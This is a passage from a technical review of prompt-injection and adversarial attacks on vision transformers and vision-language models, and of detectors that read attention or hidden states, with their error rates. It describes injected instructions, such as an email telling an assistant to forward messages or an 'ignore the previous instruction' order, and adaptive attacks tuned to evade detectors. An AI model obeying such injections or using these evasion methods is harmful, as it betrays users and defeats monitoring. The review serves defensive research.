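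Moving outliers did help against typographic attacks, in which words written on an object make CLIP misidentify it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* used text recognition to find the words and then moved the outliers onto the tokens at those locations. This reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, probably because image tokens lose most of their local content when they become outliers. Painting over the words worked about as well (7.6%), so the experiment is more useful as evidence about outliers than as a new defense. The method also depends on knowing where the harmful content is, and text recognition can't locate faint noise spread over a whole image.

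### The missing attack on registers

An attacker could try to use this mechanism in reverse by finding pixels that turn an important object's tokens into outliers, erasing their content. An attacker could also try to corrupt the information in the registers. No published attack seems to do either. Su and colleagues' survey lists only the backdoor and hallucination attacks on sinks mentioned earlier.

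One reason may be that most encoders discard their registers at the output, so attacking the registers matters only if it also corrupts the class token or the image tokens. Models such as VGGT-Ω, which keep using their registers, would be more natural targets.

An attacker would also have to find the right tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* shows that some tokens in the large version of DINOv2 receive strong attention from the class token without having a high norm. An attack that chose its targets by attention alone could therefore miss the high-norm outliers.

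The closest published work, *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), deliberately avoids high-norm tokens. It considers a system in which a device encodes an image and sends the image tokens to a language model in the cloud. The attacker intercepts the tokens and reverses the sign of every value in 10% of them. On a reading test, doing this to randomly chosen tokens reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 83.7% to 19.8%.

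Zhang and colleagues then tried to choose the most damaging tokens by estimating how much each would disturb attention. This measure favoured high-norm tokens because their values were larger, so the researchers added a penalty on them. They reasoned that normalisation inside the language model would weaken the effect of size alone.

The selection method lowered accuracy by about two points more than random choice, averaged over six models and four benchmarks. Over two fifths of that difference came from a single test, in which the accuracy of InternVL3.5-38B fell from 73.4% to 52.3%. On most of the models, reversing a random tenth of the tokens did nearly as much damage as reversing those the method selected. The main results don't show whether avoiding high-norm tokens helped.

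## Detecting attacks from attention and summary-token signals

A defender can monitor a model's aggregation points and flag inputs that disturb them, instead of changing the model to withstand attacks. Earlier sections described monitors that end a caption before a sink forms, weaken a suffix's influence on the final tokens or spot attacks on compression. Most other work of this kind tries to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or image that the model should treat only as data. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages. The model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and its architecture does not separate instructions from data.

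Several detectors catch nearly all the attacks in their own tests. But their results often don't carry over to other kinds of input, and few have been tested against a strong adaptive attack.

### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied where the last token of the prompt attends. On normal inputs, certain attention heads attend strongly to the instruction the model should follow. When the data contains an injected instruction, the same heads attend to that one instead. The paper called this shift the distraction effect and found that it was stronger for attack types that succeeded more often.

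To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made 30 attack versions by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token gave to the original instruction. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation over the normal sentences (N) and the attack sentences (A), they kept a head only if

$$\mu_N-4\sigma_N>\mu_A+4\sigma_A$$

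Here is an invented example with three heads.

| Head | Normal (mean, σ) | Attack (mean, σ) | Normal mean − 4σ | Attack mean + 4σ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.46 | Yes |
| B | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.47 | Yes |
| C | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.54 | No |

Head C has the largest difference in means, but its attention varies too much from sentence to sentence.

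The detector then averages the attention to the instruction over the kept heads. With H for these heads, I for the instruction's tokens and α for the attention from the last token, the focus score is

$$\text{focus}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{i\in I}\alpha^{h}_{i}$$

Suppose on a new input the last token gives the instruction 28% of its attention in head A and 40% in head B. The focus score is 0.34, compared with an average of 0.65 on normal sentences, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the input.

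Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two benchmarks. In Llama-3-8B, the rule for choosing heads kept only about 0.3% of them, and using all the heads instead lowered the AUC on one benchmark from 0.986 to 0.821. The main tests used standard attack templates, which nobody had optimised to evade the detector.

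### Error rates at a fixed threshold

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and a high AUC on one dataset doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work on another. Two later papers used Attention Tracker as a baseline for their own detectors and measured its errors. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on injected tool responses and on users' own requests that conflict with the system instructions. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on short and long documents.

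| Input | False alarms (%) | Missed attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool responses | 1–15 | 1–49 |
| Users' conflicting requests | 0–2 | 49–95 |
| Short documents | 0 | 53–100 |
| Long documents | 98–99 | 0 |

*Ranges for Attention Tracker over eight domains (first two rows), four datasets (third) and two datasets (last), from Jia and colleagues and Zou and colleagues.*

Attention Tracker missed no attacks in long documents because it flagged nearly every one. This is probably because a long document draws attention away from the instruction even when it contains no attack, which pushes the focus score below the threshold. Hung and colleagues had found that length made little difference, but they presumably tested a narrower range of lengths.

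AlignSentinel also uses attention, but it replaces the threshold with a trained classifier. It measures how strongly the tokens of a tool response attend to the user's request in every attention head, and distinguishes harmful instructions from helpful ones. For example, a grammar checker may advise the user to simplify long sentences, and a detector that treats every instruction as an attack would flag that advice. Jia and colleagues measured average error rates of at most 5% on three models, using their own benchmark, which GPT-4o helped write. On another benchmark, the classifier missed 4% to 16% of users' conflicting requests.

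They also tested an adaptive attack that optimised the injected text to make the classifier less likely to flag it. The classifier missed only slightly more attacks, and the attacks became much less successful. But the optimisation ran for only 50 steps, so an attacker who ran it for longer might do better.

### Attention in realistic agent tasks

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (October 2026), Kawasaki and Lee tested whether attention heads chosen on synthetic sentences also work for agents, which call tools and read the results. They used AgentDojo, which hides injections in realistic banking and workplace-chat data, and InjecAgent, which covers 17 tools. They also used LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks from a competition to fool an email assistant, and deepset, one of the benchmarks from the original paper.

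They followed the original code, which divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. This ratio excludes attention that goes to sinks elsewhere in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
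| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

*AUC averaged over five models, by the data used to choose or weight the heads, from Kawasaki and Lee.*

The heads also worked on deepset but barely worked on AgentDojo, where their AUC was 0.57. Kawasaki and Lee report no false-alarm rates, but an AUC that low makes a good threshold unlikely. Even heads chosen on AgentDojo reached only 0.62.

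Their own method, AttnDA, did much better there. It uses all the heads and gives each a weight, which apart from a small correction is

$$w_h=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_N}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

A head has a negative weight if it attends less to the instruction during an attack and a positive weight if it attends more. Attention Tracker discards the heads with positive weights. In one model on AgentDojo, those were 42% of all heads, so the distraction effect describes only part of what happens in agent tasks.

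The AgentDojo result is promising but uncertain, because the test used only 51 examples in total. AttnDA also needs labelled examples from the setting where it will run. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other benchmarks, its AUC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. They didn't test an adaptive attack on either detector. (The competition attacks in LLMail-Inject were adaptive, but their authors were trying to defeat other defenses.)

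### Probes on the final token

A detector can also read the final token's hidden state. PIShield applies a linear classifier to that state at one layer, which Zou and colleagues chose because it worked best on held-out examples. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with injected instructions. On average, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks. They report that it also remained effective against an adaptive attacker with full access to the model and the classifier.

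These are the best error rates among the text detectors tested on varied datasets. But the classifier learns to detect whether a text contains an instruction, so harmless advice in a tool response could well trigger it.

Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared PIShield with Attention Tracker on two recent open models in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They placed every input in the same template and separated attacks the model obeyed from those it ignored. They also included an "exposure probe", a linear classifier that reads the last token before the reply, built to detect when an agent has just seen an injection.

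| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

*AUC for successful attacks / failed attacks, each against the same 1,000 harmless inputs, from Gupta and Tembey.*

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may detect an obvious injection without following it. Its hidden state would then clearly indicate the injection, while its attention would stay on the user's task. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording and length.

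The exposure probe and PIShield both read a final token but show opposite patterns, so token position alone doesn't determine what a detector detects. The training data and the layer also matter.

The distinction may partly explain the poor AgentDojo result. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it, and Attention Tracker detects failed attacks poorly. Gupta and Tembey's template also clearly marks where the external content begins, which may make detection easier than in a long agent session.

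Final-token probes can also transfer badly. Kawasaki and Lee trained a probe on each benchmark in turn, and the average AUC on the other benchmarks was 0.58. This suggests that PIShield's low error rates may depend on its large and varied training set. It isn't a fair test of PIShield, though, because Kawasaki and Lee always probed the last layer and had far less training data.

Gupta and Tembey report only AUC for their main comparison. They strengthened some attacks to make the models obey more often, but didn't adapt any to the detectors.

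### Class-token detectors for images

For image classifiers, the natural place to look is the class token. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, hide half of the image tokens at random and use a second model to fill them in from the rest. If x is the image, x′ its reconstruction and c_l the class token's hidden state in layer l, the detector flags the image when

$$\|c_l(x)-c_l(x')\|_2$$

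exceeds a threshold. Reconstructing a normal image changes little, but reconstructing an adversarial one removes part of the noise, so the class token changes more. A companion detector compares the attention from the class token to the image tokens in the same way.

| Attack | Attention | Class token |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, whole image | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Transfer from a convolutional network, whole image | 0.909 | 0.963 |
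| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 |
| Attention-Fool | 0.992 | 0.757 |

*AUC on Tiny-ImageNet for a ViT-Base classifier with 16-pixel squares, from Sun and colleagues.*

The class token was better for detecting faint noise, and attention was better for detecting patches designed to capture attention. But on two other kinds of vision transformer, the class token was also the better signal for Patch-Fool. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two detectors combined missed fewer than 1% of patch attacks on two simpler datasets.

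Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, which fooled the unprotected classifier on 55.8% of images in one dataset and 42.4% in another. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined detectors reduced these rates to 24.3% and 11.6%. Hiding tokens at random makes the attack harder to optimise, although an attacker could try to average over many random choices. The reconstruction takes about 12 times as long as the classifier.

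Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, skip the reconstruction and train a linear classifier on the class token's output for clean and attacked images. The abstract reports AUCs above 0.95 on all six attacks, but the detailed results include 0.925 and 0.931 for one of the three models. These are still good scores. The main weakness is that Wu and colleagues claim Protego can withstand adaptive attacks but report no experiment testing this. An attacker can easily include a linear classifier on a known hidden state in the attack's objective.

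Neither detector covers vision-language models. LLaVA discards the class token, so an attack could in principle damage the image tokens while leaving the class token almost unchanged. Existing attacks don't seem to do this. VEAttack, for example, targets only the image tokens but also ruined CLIP's class-token predictions. Monitoring the class token might therefore catch ordinary attacks, but nobody seems to have tried it. An adaptive attacker could try to evade such a detector by adding a loss term that keeps the class token close to its original value.

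### Injections carried by images

An image can carry a prompt injection as readable text or as faint noise. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found that the text form is particularly effective against large models and takes little computing power.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how a high score can mislead developers of detectors for such text. They added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was acting as a web agent. The probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the text with gibberish, keeping the banner's position, font and colour. The same probe failed to separate malicious banners from gibberish ones (AUC about 0.49).

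The probe had probably learned to notice banners rather than malicious instructions, though the test set had only 20 injected screenshots, too few to rule out that it learned something about meaning. For injections hidden in a page's text, a classifier that used four simple numbers, including how much the injection lengthened the prompt, reached an AUC of 1.000, while the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771. Most detectors described here were tested without such controls, and some of their high scores could have a similar cause. Li and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks.

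An early approach to detecting faint adversarial noise was to ask the model an unrelated question. *PIP* (2024) tested this by giving InstructBLIP an image and a question such as whether there is a clock in it. It reports that the resulting attention maps clearly differed between clean and adversarial images, especially at a few tokens.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, instead read the outputs of attention heads rather than the attention weights. For each head, AVERT finds the directions in which these outputs differ most from those for clean images. It removes these directions from the image tokens' values and checks how much less likely the model's answer becomes. With p for the original probability of each token of the answer, p⊥ for the probability after the removal, and T for the three tokens whose log-probability drops most, the score is

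$$s=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{t\in T}\big[\log p(y_t)-\log p^{\perp}(y_t)\big]$$

AVERT flags the answer if this score is high or if the answer stays likely when an unrelated question replaces the user's. It then generates a new answer without the unusual directions. On development data, the test flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that part of the noise's effect is a change shared by the values of all image tokens. Removing that shared change stopped 90% of attacks like the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack described earlier and 54% of another kind, while removing a random direction stopped about 8%. The shared change reaches the text tokens whichever image tokens they attend to, so these attacks don't need to capture a particular image token.

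Another defense, *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), uses the gradient of the model's final hidden state to find the most influential image tokens and masks them. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on four models, masking 5% of the image tokens cut average attack success from 86–90% to at most 1.8%, and AVERT cut it to at most 0.6%. Masking kept 80–95% of ordinary performance, while AVERT kept 96–99%. The comparison doesn't test masking a random 5% of the tokens, which would show whether finding the influential ones matters.

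These attacks were made without knowledge of any defense. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of AVERT.

| Adaptive attack | Without AVERT | With AVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Survives the removal, any question | 84.4 | 25.8 |
| Survives the removal, one known question | 75.0 | 22.9 |
| Also avoids the test, any question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Also avoids the test, one known question | 16.7 | 14.6 |

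*Successful attacks (%) on Qwen2-VL at 16/255, from Nguyen and colleagues.*

The first attack succeeds about a quarter of the time, far more often than an ordinary one. The last row shows that AVERT stops few of the attacks that avoid its test, so its protection there comes from the difficulty of making such an attack. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the signals AVERT tests come from the injection itself, so hiding them weakens the attack. That may be true, but a success rate of zero on the undefended model could also mean that the optimisation failed, and a better optimiser might find stronger attacks.

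### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, while most real inputs are harmless. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be correct.

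In general, with d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Correct alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 1 | 0.94 |
| PIShield | 98.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| AVERT's test | 99.5 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Attention Tracker, tool responses | 86 | 8.6 | 0.10 |

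*Correct alarms calculated for one attack in 10,000 inputs, using average rates from Zou and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Jia and colleagues.*

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. For that share to reach half, the detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. A detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A developer would therefore need roughly 30,000 harmless inputs to confirm a rate of 0.01%, while Gupta and Tembey used 1,000.

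False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many inputs per task. If a detector checks 50 tool responses per task and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does after an alarm. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks would be hard to justify in most products, but running a slower check on 1% of inputs could add little computation. AVERT's false alarms do relatively little harm because the user still gets an answer, though a slightly less reliable one. The share of inputs that are attacks also varies. If it is one in 100, 49% of the alarms from the detector in the example are correct.

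### Getting the signals out of a model

Attention detectors also need the table of attention weights, which optimised attention code doesn't return when it computes a head's output. Gupta and Tembey therefore had to use slower standard code for Attention Tracker, whereas PIShield could keep the optimised version.

In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing the full attention tables for 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, while a hidden-state classifier needed 2.2 GB. The tables grow with the square of the input length, so the extra memory would rise from about 8 GB to about 32 GB at 4,096 tokens. This is largely an engineering problem, because Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the last token's row of each table. Software that saved just that row would need far less memory, but Kawasaki and Lee left this for future work.

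Newer architectures limit which layers a detector can use. Qwen3.6, a hybrid model, provides full attention weights in only every fourth layer, ten layers in all. Attention Tracker still found 19 suitable heads in those layers and was the best detector of successful attacks, so a small number of full-attention layers may be enough. Most layers in Gemma 4 attend only to recent tokens, so in a long prompt their heads can't attend to an instruction near the beginning, whether or not there is an attack.

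Only the provider of a closed model can read its attention weights or hidden states. Zou and colleagues suggest that others could run PIShield on a small open model to screen text before sending it to the closed one. This makes sense for a detector that looks for instructions in the text. It is less suitable for Attention Tracker, which measures whether an injection has drawn a particular model's attention, because an attack that distracts the closed model may not affect the small one.
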